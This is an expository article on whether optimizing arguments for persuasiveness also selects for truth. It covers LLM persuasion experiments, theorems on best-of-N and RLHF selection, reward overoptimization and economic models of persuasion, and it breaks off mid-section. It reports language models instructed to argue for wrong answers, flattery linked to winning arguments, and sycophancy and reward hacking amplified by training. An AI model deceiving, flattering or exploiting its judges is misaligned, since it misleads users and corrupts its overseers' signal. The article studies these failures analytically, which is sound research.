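# Whether Optimizing Arguments for Persuasiveness Also Selects for Truth

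## What it means to select arguments for persuasiveness

People often choose between arguments by which one convinces them. Developers train artificial intelligence (AI) systems in a similar way. A person or another model reads the system's answers and picks the one that looks better, and training then makes similar answers more frequent. Theorists of rhetoric have long asked whether this kind of selection also makes the answers true more often, and machine learning researchers now ask the same question. It is hard to answer because an argument can be convincing because of the facts or because of the reader's weaknesses.

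*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty on a small scale with a quiz experiment. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten two-option questions, and chatted with a persuader as they answered. For each question, the experimenters randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and told only the persuader which. Some persuaders were people, who earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer. The others were instances of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, instructed to do the same job. Quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful. They chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it, and the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for that. With human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%.

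By this measure, truth helped a great deal, but the quiz takers already knew some of the answers. A control group with no persuader got 70.2% right. Against that baseline, Claude's honest arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, and its deceptive ones lowered it by 15.1. (The study scored accuracy separately from compliance, and the two do not match exactly.) The deceptive arguments had the larger effect in percentage points, but there were also more correct answers to overturn than errors to fix. The honest arguments removed about 41% of the errors that people made alone, while the deceptive ones removed about 22% of the correct answers.

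### The basic terms

*Persuasiveness* is how often, or how far, an argument moves a judge or audience toward its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. The *judge* is the person or model that reads the arguments and decides which answer is right. *Ground truth* is a correct answer established independently of the arguments, against which a judgement can be scored. A process is *truth-tracking* when it leads to a conclusion more often if that conclusion is true than if it is false. Anyone with a judge can measure persuasiveness, but measuring truth-tracking also requires ground truth, which is a large part of why developers optimize for persuasiveness.

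The quiz was a *consultancy*, in which a single speaker tries to convince a judge of one answer, right or wrong. In a *debate*, two speakers argue for opposing answers, or one defends an answer and the other attacks it.

Claude wrote its replies in the quiz without any selection among arguments. The simplest method of selection is *best-of-N*, which means drawing N candidate outputs, scoring each and keeping the highest-scoring one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, drew up to sixteen candidate arguments and kept the one that a scoring model rated most persuasive. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, adjusting it so that outputs that receive high reward become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (*RLHF*), the reward comes from people's judgements, usually through a second model trained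 to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In *RLAIF*, an AI judge replaces the people. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly any such process favours high-scoring outputs, and it increases, for example, with a larger N or longer training.

In all these procedures, the score is a judge's verdict, so truth affects it only as far as the judge can tell true from false. If the judge makes systematic errors, a process can raise its score by exploiting them instead of doing the intended task. Machine-learning researchers call this *reward hacking*, and *judge hacking* is the case where the errors are a judge's. A familiar result is *sycophancy*, in which the model agrees with a user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong. If people rate agreement highly, training makes agreement more common, even if nobody intends it.

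### Three separate questions

Writers on this subject often conflate three questions: whether true claims are easier to argue for than false ones, whether that advantage grows as speakers become more skilled, and whether the judge ends up more accurate. Answering yes to any one of these doesn't answer the other two.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) offers recent evidence on whether truth is easier to argue. In four experiments, people first answered questions about science, logic, probability and general facts, then discussed some of them with an advisor instructed to argue for a particular answer. An exploratory analysis pooled the conversations in which the advisor's track record could not distort the comparison. Language models that argued against the listener's first answer won 81% of the time when they argued for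 the correct answer and 71% when they argued for an incorrect one.

That figure is an average, and the advantage of truth depended strongly on how confident listeners were in their first answer. The fitted advantage was about one percentage point for people who were 50% confident and about seventeen for those who were 90% confident. Almost all of the difference came from confident people whose first answer was right and who resisted a false argument. Much of the apparent advantage of truth therefore came from what listeners already knew. The advantage may also be smaller when a language model makes the argument. In the one experiment with human advisors, they won 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while a language model won 78% and 63% of the time. The difference between those two gaps was not statistically significant.

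The second question, about skill, requires speakers of different strength, and the quiz allows a rough comparison between Claude and human persuaders. Claude was more persuasive for both right and wrong answers, but its lead was 3.5 points for right answers and 10.3 for wrong ones, so the advantage of arguing for the truth was about 50 points for humans and about 43 for Claude. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, since humans arguing for right answers were already close to the maximum score. Measured in odds, which partly adjust for the ceiling, Claude's lead was nearly the same for both, at a factor of roughly 1.4 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. Khan and colleagues found a different trend in debates about science-fiction stories, where the more persuasive debaters gained more from having the correct answer.

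Suppose a single speaker argues for right and wrong answers equally often. Let *t* be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts (the *false positive rate*). The judge's accuracy is then (*t* + 1 − *f*)/2. If *t* is 90% and *f* is 60%, truth has a thirty-point advantage, but the judge is correct only 65% of the time. A judge who would have been correct 70% of the time alone therefore does worse after hearing the speaker.

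Something close to this happened in the quiz, where accuracy averaged across the honest and deceptive halves was about 68.8% with Claude and 70.2% with human persuaders, compared with 70.2% for people who took the quiz alone. These differences are too small to mean much, but the advice clearly did not help overall, even though people followed honest advice much more often than deceptive advice. The format also matters. Khan and colleagues found that as speakers became more persuasive, judge accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy.

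### Older answers

Plato's *Gorgias* contains the classic statement of the view that skill in persuasion does not depend on truth. Gorgias, a teacher of rhetoric, says that an orator will convince a crowd about health better than a doctor will. Socrates gets him to concede that this is true only of a crowd ignorant of medicine. The orator therefore doesn't need to know the facts, only how to appear to know more than the expert. Gorgias sees this as an advantage, because the orator can learn one art and skip all the others. He also compares rhetoric to boxing, whose teachers are not to blame if a pupil uses the skill unfairly.

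Aristotle's *Rhetoric* holds that true and just things naturally tend to prevail and are practically always easier to prove and to believe in, so when a court decides wrongly, the speakers who lost are at fault. He advises speakers to learn to argue both sides so that they can see the facts clearly and answer an opponent who argues unfairly. But even exact knowledge will not let a speaker convince some audiences. Aristotle compares moving a judge to anger, envy or pity to warping a carpenter's rule before using it, and he approves of courts that forbid talk about irrelevant matters. Because jurors decide other people's affairs, they are more likely than citizens in an assembly to surrender to the disputants instead of judging between them.

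In both works, the outcome depends on the judge's knowledge and disposition, so they disagree less than their reputations suggest. The confidence effect that Jones and colleagues measured fits the views of both Socrates and Aristotle.

The most quoted statement of the hope that truth wins in open argument comes from John Milton's *Areopagitica* (1644), which asked Parliament to reconsider the press licensing it had introduced a year earlier (Solomon, *History Speaks*). Milton asked who ever knew Truth beaten by Falsehood "in a free and open encounter". This is a rhetorical question rather than an argument, and it doesn't specify what makes an encounter "free and open". In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned a similar expectation into a proposal for training AI systems against each other before a human judge. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a debate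 "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical matter.

John Stuart Mill defended open discussion without assuming that truth would win. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that those who suppress an opinion may be suppressing a true one, because they are not infallible, and that stifling it would be an evil even if they were sure it was false. According to SparkNotes's summary of the passage, Mill also denied that truth always triumphs over persecution. He pointed to Marcus Aurelius, a just and kind emperor who still persecuted the Christians. This position is more cautious than Milton's, since one can think open argument is better than any censor and still expect falsehood to win many of the contests. Mill's case gives little support to using the winner of an argument as a training signal, because it concerns what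 authorities should permit and does not address how often the winning side is right.

### Methods that favour the truth and methods that favour anyone

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017) distinguishes *symmetric* methods of winning, which work equally well for whoever uses them, from *asymmetric* ones, which work better for the side that is right. Alexander classes violence, rhetoric and engaging documentaries as symmetric. A health institute can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film someone whom tobacco-funded research saved. A side that relies on symmetric methods can therefore win only by luck or by having better film-makers. Logical debate is asymmetric, at least in ideal conditions, which Alexander grants "may or may not ever happen in real life".

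Selection for persuasiveness may favour both kinds of method, each in proportion to how well it works on the judge. More selection should produce more sound proof if that persuades the judge, but if flattery also works, it should produce more flattery too, for both true and false answers.

In the conversations that Jones and colleagues collected, language models used mathematics and appeals to general principles more often when they argued for true answers, as one would expect of asymmetric methods. Mathematics had no significant association with success, but a flattering first message was associated with about two and a half times the odds of winning the listener over. Only an experiment that assigned flattery at random could show that it caused the success. Selecting messages only by whether they won would favour flattering ones whether or not flattery was the cause.

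### Why the question matters now

Developers use judgements as a training signal because they have no formula for most of what they want. Irving and colleagues describe three levels of difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and a model can imitate them. People cannot perform other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognize when they are done well. At the hardest level, the answers have flaws too subtle for an unaided person to detect. A judge still gives a verdict on these answers, and training still favours whatever the judge approves. As models take on harder work, more of their answers fall into this last class.

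Users are in much the same position as the judges. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues gave students four conversations with a model that was either always right or always wrong, then had the model argue against the correct answer in which each student was most confident. Among students who learned the right answer after every conversation, the model with the good record talked 67% out of their correct answer, and the model with the bad record only 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference within the range of chance, so four consecutive wrong answers did not measurably reduce the model's persuasiveness.

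This kind of feedback is uncommon outside the laboratory. Financial, dietary and career advice takes a long time to show results. A job application can fail for too many reasons for anyone to confidently blame the advice, and in many disputes about history, politics or personal relationships, nobody can ever confirm the correct answer.

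## How selection pressure changes the share of true arguments

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) wrote *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to explain why sycophancy often increases after training on human preferences. They worked out exactly how a judge's scores determine what selection favours, both for reward training and for best-of-N. Their basic theorems hold for any trait of a response that can be expressed as a number, including whether an argument's conclusion is true. They do not apply the theorems to truth themselves, so what follows extends their work.

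### The covariance result

Call the model before selection the *base model*. It produces each argument *y* with some probability, and the judge gives that argument a reward *r*(*y*). Training usually balances reward against a penalty for leaving the base model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then tries to maximize

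average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base model.

A larger β makes the penalty weaker, so β measures optimization pressure. The exact solution multiplies each argument's base probability by exp(β*r*) and divides by *Z*, the average of exp(β*r*) under the base model, so that the probabilities sum to one. Real training only approximates this solution.

Now let *g* be 1 for an argument with a true conclusion and 0 for any other, so that the average of *g* is the share of true arguments. After training, this average is the base-model average of *g* × exp(β*r*), divided by *Z*. Subtracting the old average gives

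change in the share of true arguments = Cov(*g*, exp(β*r*)) / *Z*.

The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, both under the base model. It is positive when true arguments have larger weights exp(β*r*) on average than false ones. If *p* is the original share of true arguments, the change in that share equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the two average weights, divided by *Z*. Moderate pressure therefore changes the share little when the base model almost always or almost never argues for the truth.

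For best-of-N, let *U* be an argument's quantile, meaning the share of the base model's arguments that score no higher. If there are no ties, a given draw wins when the other N − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability *U*^(N−1). Any of the N draws can be the winner, so the share of true arguments after selection is N times the average of *g* × *U*^(N−1). The average of *U*^(N−1) alone is 1/N, and so

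change in the share of true arguments = N × Cov(*g*, *U*^(N−1)).

Training and best-of-N both raise the share of true arguments if true arguments are more common among the high scorers than in the whole pool. More selection pressure puts more weight on the very highest scores. Training uses the size of the reward, while best-of-N uses only the ranking.

### An example where truth gains and then loses

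Suppose half the arguments in a pool are true. True arguments always score 2, while false arguments score 1 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1. Best-of-N returns a true argument when no draw scores 3 and at least one scores 2, which has probability 0.95^N − 0.45^N.

| Candidates (N) | Returns a true argument | Returns a false argument scoring 1 | Returns a false argument scoring 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
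| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 2 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 77% | 4% | 19% |
| 8 | 66% | under 1% | 34% |
| 16 | 44% | under 1% | 56% |
| 64 | 4% | under 1% | 96% |

The first few extra candidates make the selected argument more likely to be true, because it becomes unlikely that every candidate is a weak false argument. Further candidates mostly increase the chance of drawing an exceptionally persuasive false argument, which would be selected over any true ones.

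The argument this judge scores highest out of 64 candidates is almost always false, even though the judge is very good by ordinary standards. True arguments average 2 and false ones 1.2. If the judge accepted everything that scored at least 2, it would accept every true argument and a tenth of the false ones, for an accuracy of 95%.

Penalized training on the same pool follows a similar curve. The share of true arguments is 1/(1 + 0.9exp(−β) + 0.1exp(β)). It peaks at 62.5% when β is about 1.1, returns to 50% at about 2.2 and then falls toward zero. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample of the same kind, in which a few very high rewards reverse the effect's direction as β grows.

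They also derive a simpler condition for weak pressure. When β is small, exp(β*r*) is close to 1 + β*r*, so the change in the share of true arguments is approximately β*p*(1 − *p*) times the gap between the average rewards of true and false arguments. Under this *mean-gap condition*, a little training raises the share of true arguments if they score higher on average than false ones. The condition gives only the initial direction of the change. In the example, the gap is 0.8 and the initial gain is 0.2β.

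For best-of-N, whether the share of true arguments initially rises or falls depends on whether a random true argument beats a random false one more than half the time. Best-of-N and training can therefore move the share in opposite directions. If the exceptional false arguments scored 30 instead of 3, false arguments would average 3.9, and training would reduce the share of true arguments from the start. The best-of-N table would not change, because the ranking would be the same. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a related result, that best-of-N avoids the most severe failures of KL-penalized training for a broad class of reward distributions.

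### Why a better average does not protect the top

The scores in the example are artificial, but smoother distributions can behave in the same way. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of *n* draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 log *n*). The mean contributes a fixed amount, while the contribution of the spread keeps growing. If incorrect answers have a lower mean but a larger spread, they eventually win, at around

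*n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

If the means are one point apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this rough formula gives a crossover of about 7 candidates. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, the crossover is about 3,000. A modest error in estimating the spread can therefore change the safe number of candidates by a factor of hundreds.

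Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyze the same issue by score quantile. At N = 64, the selected answer comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. The accuracy of best-of-N can decline as N grows only if, somewhere among the higher scores, a better score starts to mean a lower chance of being correct. They also show that, when the score is true quality plus an independent error, the effect of selection depends on how the errors are distributed. With normally distributed errors, selection keeps helping. With Laplace errors, whose tails are somewhat heavier, the benefit levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common, the top scores eventually reflect almost nothing but error, and the share of correct answers returns to its level without selection.

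Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, simulated best-of-N selection with up to 65,536 candidates. True utility rose steadily when errors were normally distributed, but selection never achieved significant true utility when errors followed the very heavy-tailed Lévy distribution. They also argue that a KL penalty does not solve the problem when errors are heavy-tailed.

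Independent errors of this kind can cancel the benefit of selection, but as selection pressure grows without limit, they don't make the result worse than a random draw. The result becomes worse only if the errors favour false arguments among those rated highest, for example because errors are larger for false arguments. This may well happen with persuasion, since a speaker who ignores the facts has more freedom to say whatever suits the judge. Such a speaker's arguments could include both the least and the most convincing in the pool.

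It is less clear how common the problem is in practice. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, mostly in mathematics and programming. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often varied more, the combination that predicts eventual decline. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. The top-scoring answers were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, and all six involved writing code. One of those showed a clear rise and fall, peaking at two candidates and losing 5.9 percentage points by 32.

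The two findings are compatible, since a fault in the top thousandth of scores has almost no effect when choosing the best of 32 answers. Gui and colleagues prove that results from a pool of any finite size can't guarantee that larger pools are safe. Both studies also scored answers to problems with checkable solutions, where the reward models had some chance of identifying correct answers, and neither tested arguments written to persuade.

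### How raters' bias enters the reward

In RLHF the scores come from a model fitted to people's choices, so bias in those choices can produce a harmful gap. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the difference between two rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first response to the second. Shapira and colleagues consider pairs in which one response agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it. If the formula fits the raters and data are unlimited, the average reward gap between agreement and correction equals the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement. Where agreement has the higher average reward, weak training makes it more common. The same algebra applies to pairs of false and true arguments.

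A response can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds. Suppose the agreeing response has a 60% chance of winning in nine pairs out of ten and a 1% chance in the tenth. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction. The few falsehoods that nearly everybody rejects outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. When raters' choices do not fit the formula, the bias guarantees a gap in the reward only if it exceeds a margin that depends on the size of the misfit.

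Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because that person shares the mistake.

One study tested whether reward models score agreeing with a user differently from correcting them, and whether that difference predicts the effect of selection. For each of several thousand questions containing a user's mistaken belief or challenge, the researchers had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then applied best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, to answers from a different model. As N grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward favoured it and less common on the rest. Selecting with the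 same reward model can thus make true answers more common on most questions and less common on a large minority. One weakness is that the agreeing and correcting responses were written under different instructions, so the scores may partly reflect a preference for an encouraging style.

As a remedy, they propose an *agreement penalty*, which subtracts λ from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. They set λ to (1/β) × log(*m*₁/*m*₀), where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights exp(β*r*) of agreeing and correcting responses, or to zero if that is negative. This is the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement, and they prove that it changes the trained model less, in KL divergence, than any other method that does so. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy already present in the base model.

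The paper contains no experiment with this penalty. Using it requires knowing which beliefs are false and having a reliable detector of agreement, and the model may learn during training to exploit the detector's mistakes. A similar penalty on false arguments would require a way to identify them, which could be used to select for truth directly.

### What over-optimization experiments measured

Researchers had measured a rise and fall of this general shape before the covariance theorems. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human ratings by letting a large "gold" reward model play the human. Its choices trained smaller *proxy* reward models, and the experimenters then optimized against the proxies while tracking the gold score. The gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy score kept climbing. With *d* for the square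 root of the KL divergence from the base model, they fitted the gold score as

*d*(*a* − *bd*) for best-of-N, and *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where *a* and *b* are constants that differ between the two methods. They chose the best-of-N formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons delayed or reduced the decline. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and gave no measurable improvement in gold score at a given distance.

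Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training examples, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops improving answers. The highest scores are often the least reliable, partly because the proxy was trained on few answers like the ones that receive them.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports similar curves for methods that train on preferences directly, so doing without a separate reward model does not remove the problem. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides one. The best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log *M* or of *K*, whichever is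 smaller, where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Optimization pressure should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. The formula fitted well in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates. Under this rough law, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons.

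The experiments with a gold model all measured success by another model's preferences. Their curves show how far a proxy departs from this simulated rater, but the rater's preferences may also depart from the facts. Gao and colleagues name this gap between the rater and the facts as the main limitation of their study. Training the proxy on more comparisons doesn't reduce that gap, because it only makes the proxy match the rater more closely, including the rater's mistakes.

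### How much a verdict tells us

So far the question has been what selection does to the pool. A user who sees one convincing argument has a related question, which is how much its success should count as evidence. The answer is the *likelihood ratio*,

P(persuaded | true) / P(persuaded | false).

This ratio is *t*/*f* in the earlier notation. Multiplying the prior odds that the conclusion is true by *t*/*f* gives the odds after the judge is persuaded.

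In the earlier case, with *t* at 90% and *f* at 60%, the ratio is 1.5, and successful persuasion raises the probability that a conclusion is true from 50% to 60%. Suppose training raises *t* to 99% and *f* to 90%. The speaker now persuades more often, but the ratio falls to 1.1, and successful persuasion raises the probability only to 52%. A failure to persuade is more informative than before, lowering the probability to 9% instead of 20%, but it happens in fewer than 6% of cases. In the quiz described earlier, the ratio was about 2.4 for human persuaders and 1.9 for Claude.

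A likelihood ratio measured before optimization can also mislead afterwards. In the example pool, a score of at least 2 has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of truth, but a score of exactly 3 has a ratio of zero because no true argument scores 3. Heavy selection picks mostly arguments that score 3, so someone who still relied on the ratio of 10 would be confident that the selected arguments were true and would nearly always be wrong.

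### What the model leaves out

The theorems assume a fixed pool of possible arguments, which selection only reweights, but a model in training may discover arguments that the base model would almost never produce. The theorems also assume a fixed judge, but people can grow suspicious of a style they have seen too often, and developers can collect new ratings as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining on new ratings should reduce over-optimization, though it would not remove the part caused by simple noise in the scores.

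The theorems also do not describe what the speaker believes about its feedback. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that cannot distinguish approval from accuracy and keeps learning from reactions to its own behaviour. Depending on the rewards, the agent either settles into stable sycophancy or keeps switching back and forth between behaviours, and a single covariance cannot represent that switching.

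The most important omission from both theorems is an opponent who replies. The judge scores each argument alone, whereas in a debate the score also depends on what the other side says about it. Suppose a rival in the example exposes nine out of ten of the false arguments that would have scored 3, lowering their score to 1. Best-of-64 then returns a true argument 73% of the time, up from 4%. This share still falls as more candidates are added, to about 8% at 512. A rival can also attack true arguments, and selecting rebuttals for persuasiveness would strengthen those attacks too. Replies therefore help only if they lower the scores of false arguments more than those of true ones.

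## Economic models of persuasion and rival persuaders

The covariance results treat the judge as a fixed scoring rule. Economists usually model a listener who knows that the speaker wants something and interprets each message and omission accordingly. How much she learns depends mostly on whether she can check the speaker's claims and whether someone with opposite interests is also speaking.

### Facts that a listener can check

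Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyses a salesman who knows several facts about a product and earns a commission that grows with the amount sold. He may hide facts or describe them vaguely, but he cannot misstate them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him. The salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the purchase, including unfavourable facts, if the buyer understands his motives.

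Suppose a product has a quality grade from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and a seller can either prove the grade or stay silent. If all sellers stayed silent, buyers would expect an average grade of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would gain by proving theirs. Silence would then mean a grade between 1 and 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 would prove theirs too. That would leave grades 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would also gain by proving theirs. Only sellers with a 1 have no reason to speak, so buyers correctly assume that a silent seller has a 1. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

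Milgrom proves the general result without these rounds. A salesman can always prove all the facts, so he never gives a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than they would. A buyer who interprets reports correctly makes estimates that are right on average. Estimates that are never too low and are right on average cannot be too high either, so every report leads to the same purchase as full disclosure. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

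The proof assumes that disclosure is free, that reports are never false and that the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something. If half of the sellers in the example could not prove their grade, buyers would not know whether a silent seller was hiding a bad grade or lacked proof. Sellers who could prove a grade of 1 or 2 would then stay silent, and buyers would expect a silent seller's grade to be about 2.6.

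Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only *k* facts. In one equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone), the salesman shows the *k* most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one shown. This requires the buyer to know how many facts the salesman chose from. Suppose a test comes out favourably 70% of the time for a good product and 30% of the time for a bad one. A favourable result from the only test has a likelihood ratio of 2.3. If the salesman ran two tests and showed the better result, the ratio is 1.8, and with ten tests it is 1.03. Someone reading the winner of a best-of-N selection has the same problem, and usually doesn't know N.

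### When a rival can replace a sceptical listener

Many listeners lack the knowledge or suspicion that unravelling requires. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between speakers can make up for this. They found that competition may be unnecessary when the listener is sophisticated and well informed, but is generally not enough when she isn't. But if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate her need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication.

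In a two-sided dispute, every fact that matters helps one side, and that side will present it if it can. So even a judge who takes everything at face value and never thinks about omissions sees all the evidence. But two rival companies that sell the same diet pill under different names would both prefer to hide a study showing that the ingredient doesn't work, so their competition would not reveal it.

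### The prosecutor's choice of investigation

In these disclosure models, the speaker already has the facts. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) instead consider a speaker who chooses what to investigate. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask expert witnesses. The law requires him to report everything he finds, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation. The judge wants to reach the right verdict. She initially puts the probability of guilt at 30% and convicts if the evidence raises it to at least 50%.

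Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits all 100 and is right 70 times. With a perfect investigation, she would convict the 30 guilty ones. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. It then points to guilt for 60 defendants, half of them innocent. The judge considers each of these 60 exactly 50% likely to be guilty and convicts them all. She acquits the other 40, who are all innocent. The conviction rate has risen from 0 to 60%, but she is still right 70 times.

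The prosecutor tells no lies, and the judge makes no errors of reasoning. Bayes's rule requires only that her estimates of the probability of guilt average out to the 30% she started with. The prosecutor arranges for her to end at 0% in 40 of 100 cases and at 50%, just enough to convict, in the other 60. She would acquit without further evidence, so he loses nothing by making the evidence of innocence conclusive. His highest possible conviction rate is her prior divided by her threshold for conviction, here 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

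This investigation tracks truth by the definition used so far, because it leads to the conviction of all of the guilty and 43% of the innocent. The likelihood ratio is 2.3, about the same as for the human persuaders in the quiz. But the prosecutor has designed the investigation so that the judge is no more accurate when she acts on it than when she ignores it.

She could do better by committing in advance to a stricter standard. If the prosecutor knew that she would convict only if guilt was at least 90% likely, his best investigation would lead to about 33 convictions, about three of them of innocent defendants, and she would be right about 97% of the time. But the commitment is hard to keep, because a judge who cares only about getting this verdict right would rather convict when the evidence makes guilt 60% likely.

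A judge who reasons this way can't become less accurate on average by listening, because she can always ignore the speaker. The earlier hypothetical judge who did worse after listening must therefore have misunderstood how the speaker chose what to say.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) built training environments based on this theory and used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter language model to shift the stance of another model, the receiver, on disputed claims. The trained model's persuasion gains became comparable to those of much larger models, and the improvement carried over to other receivers. The reward depended on how far the receiver's stance moved in the desired direction, so the results do not show whether receivers became better informed. Forty-five people reviewed transcripts to check that the receiver changed its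 views in reasonable ways, but the training included no human listeners.

### Adding a defence lawyer

In *Competition in Persuasion* (2011), Gentzkow and Kamenica add a defence lawyer who always wants an acquittal and can also commission any investigation. Working alone, this lawyer would investigate nothing, and the judge would acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time. With both lawyers, the only equilibrium in which neither randomizes is full revelation, so the judge convicts exactly the 30% who are guilty.

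Each lawyer can add information but cannot remove what the other has supplied. If the judge is 50% sure of guilt and about to convict, the defence gains from a conclusive test, which would clear half of such defendants. If she is 20% sure and about to acquit, the prosecutor gains from the same test, which would prove a fifth of such defendants guilty. So until the judge is certain, at least one lawyer has a reason to investigate further.

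This result depends on the lawyers having no important interest in common. In a variant, the judge must decide whether the CIA obtained a defendant's confession to terrorism legally or by torture, and both lawyers want to keep terrorist organizations from learning the answer. Full revelation remains the only equilibrium if the lawyers care little about secrecy, but neither reveals anything if they care enough. At one intermediate level (a weight of 16, between the cutoffs of 4 and 25 for those two outcomes), they can stop revealing information once the judge is 75% sure either way, so she may be right only 75% of the time.

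An advertising example in the same paper shows that rivals can fully reveal one fact and leave another unclear. Two firms each sell a product, and either both products are good, both are bad, or only the second firm's is good. When the firms compete, consumers learn for certain whether the second firm's product is the only good one. If it isn't, they may still not know whether both products are good or both are bad, because each firm would rather they believe that both are good than that both are bad.

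Gentzkow and Kamenica say their results need strong assumptions. Investigations cost nothing, and every speaker can carry out any investigation. The judge can also process everything she receives without effort, so no speaker can bury a rival's evidence under useless messages. They cite a result by Li and Norman that adding a speaker can reduce the information revealed when speakers take turns. However, they also cite work by Dewatripont and Tirole showing that, when information is costly to gather, hiring two opposed advocates works better than hiring one unbiased investigator.

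### Talk that nobody can check

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that the listener cannot verify and that have no direct effect on the sender's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a biased adviser can still convey some information, but only vaguely. In equilibrium, the adviser reports which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose that the right amount to spend on a repair is between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. The customer wants to spend exactly that amount, and the builder wants the customer to spend 10 more. If the customer believed exact figures, the builder would add 10 to each one. But the builder can credibly say whether the amount is below or above 30. The customer then spends the middle of the reported range, which is 15 or 65. When the right amount is 30, the builder wants the customer to spend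 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so either report serves the builder equally well. If the builder wanted the customer to spend 25 more, no informative message would be credible.

A persuader who wants the same verdict regardless of the truth has no such common ground with the listener. If some unverifiable message made conviction more likely, a prosecutor would send it whether the defendant was guilty or innocent, so a rational judge would learn nothing from it. The persuaders in the quiz had this kind of incentive, yet people followed them much more often when they argued for the right answer. The quiz takers must have been able to check the arguments to some extent, if only against what they already knew.

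A second adviser can help even when the decision maker cannot check what either adviser says. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) analyzes a decision maker who consults two perfectly informed but biased experts, one after the other. Consulting the second expert is never worthwhile if both are biased in the same direction, but it always is if their biases are opposed, although the decision maker still does not learn everything. The paper shows that allowing a rebuttal makes full revelation possible when the biases are opposed.

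### Debates too short for all the evidence

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) drops the assumption that the judge can hear everything. Five facts bear on a decision, each favouring one side, and the right decision is the one that most of them favour. Both debaters know all five facts, can't lie, and may raise only facts in their own favour. The judge has time to hear only two facts and needs a rule for deciding who has won.

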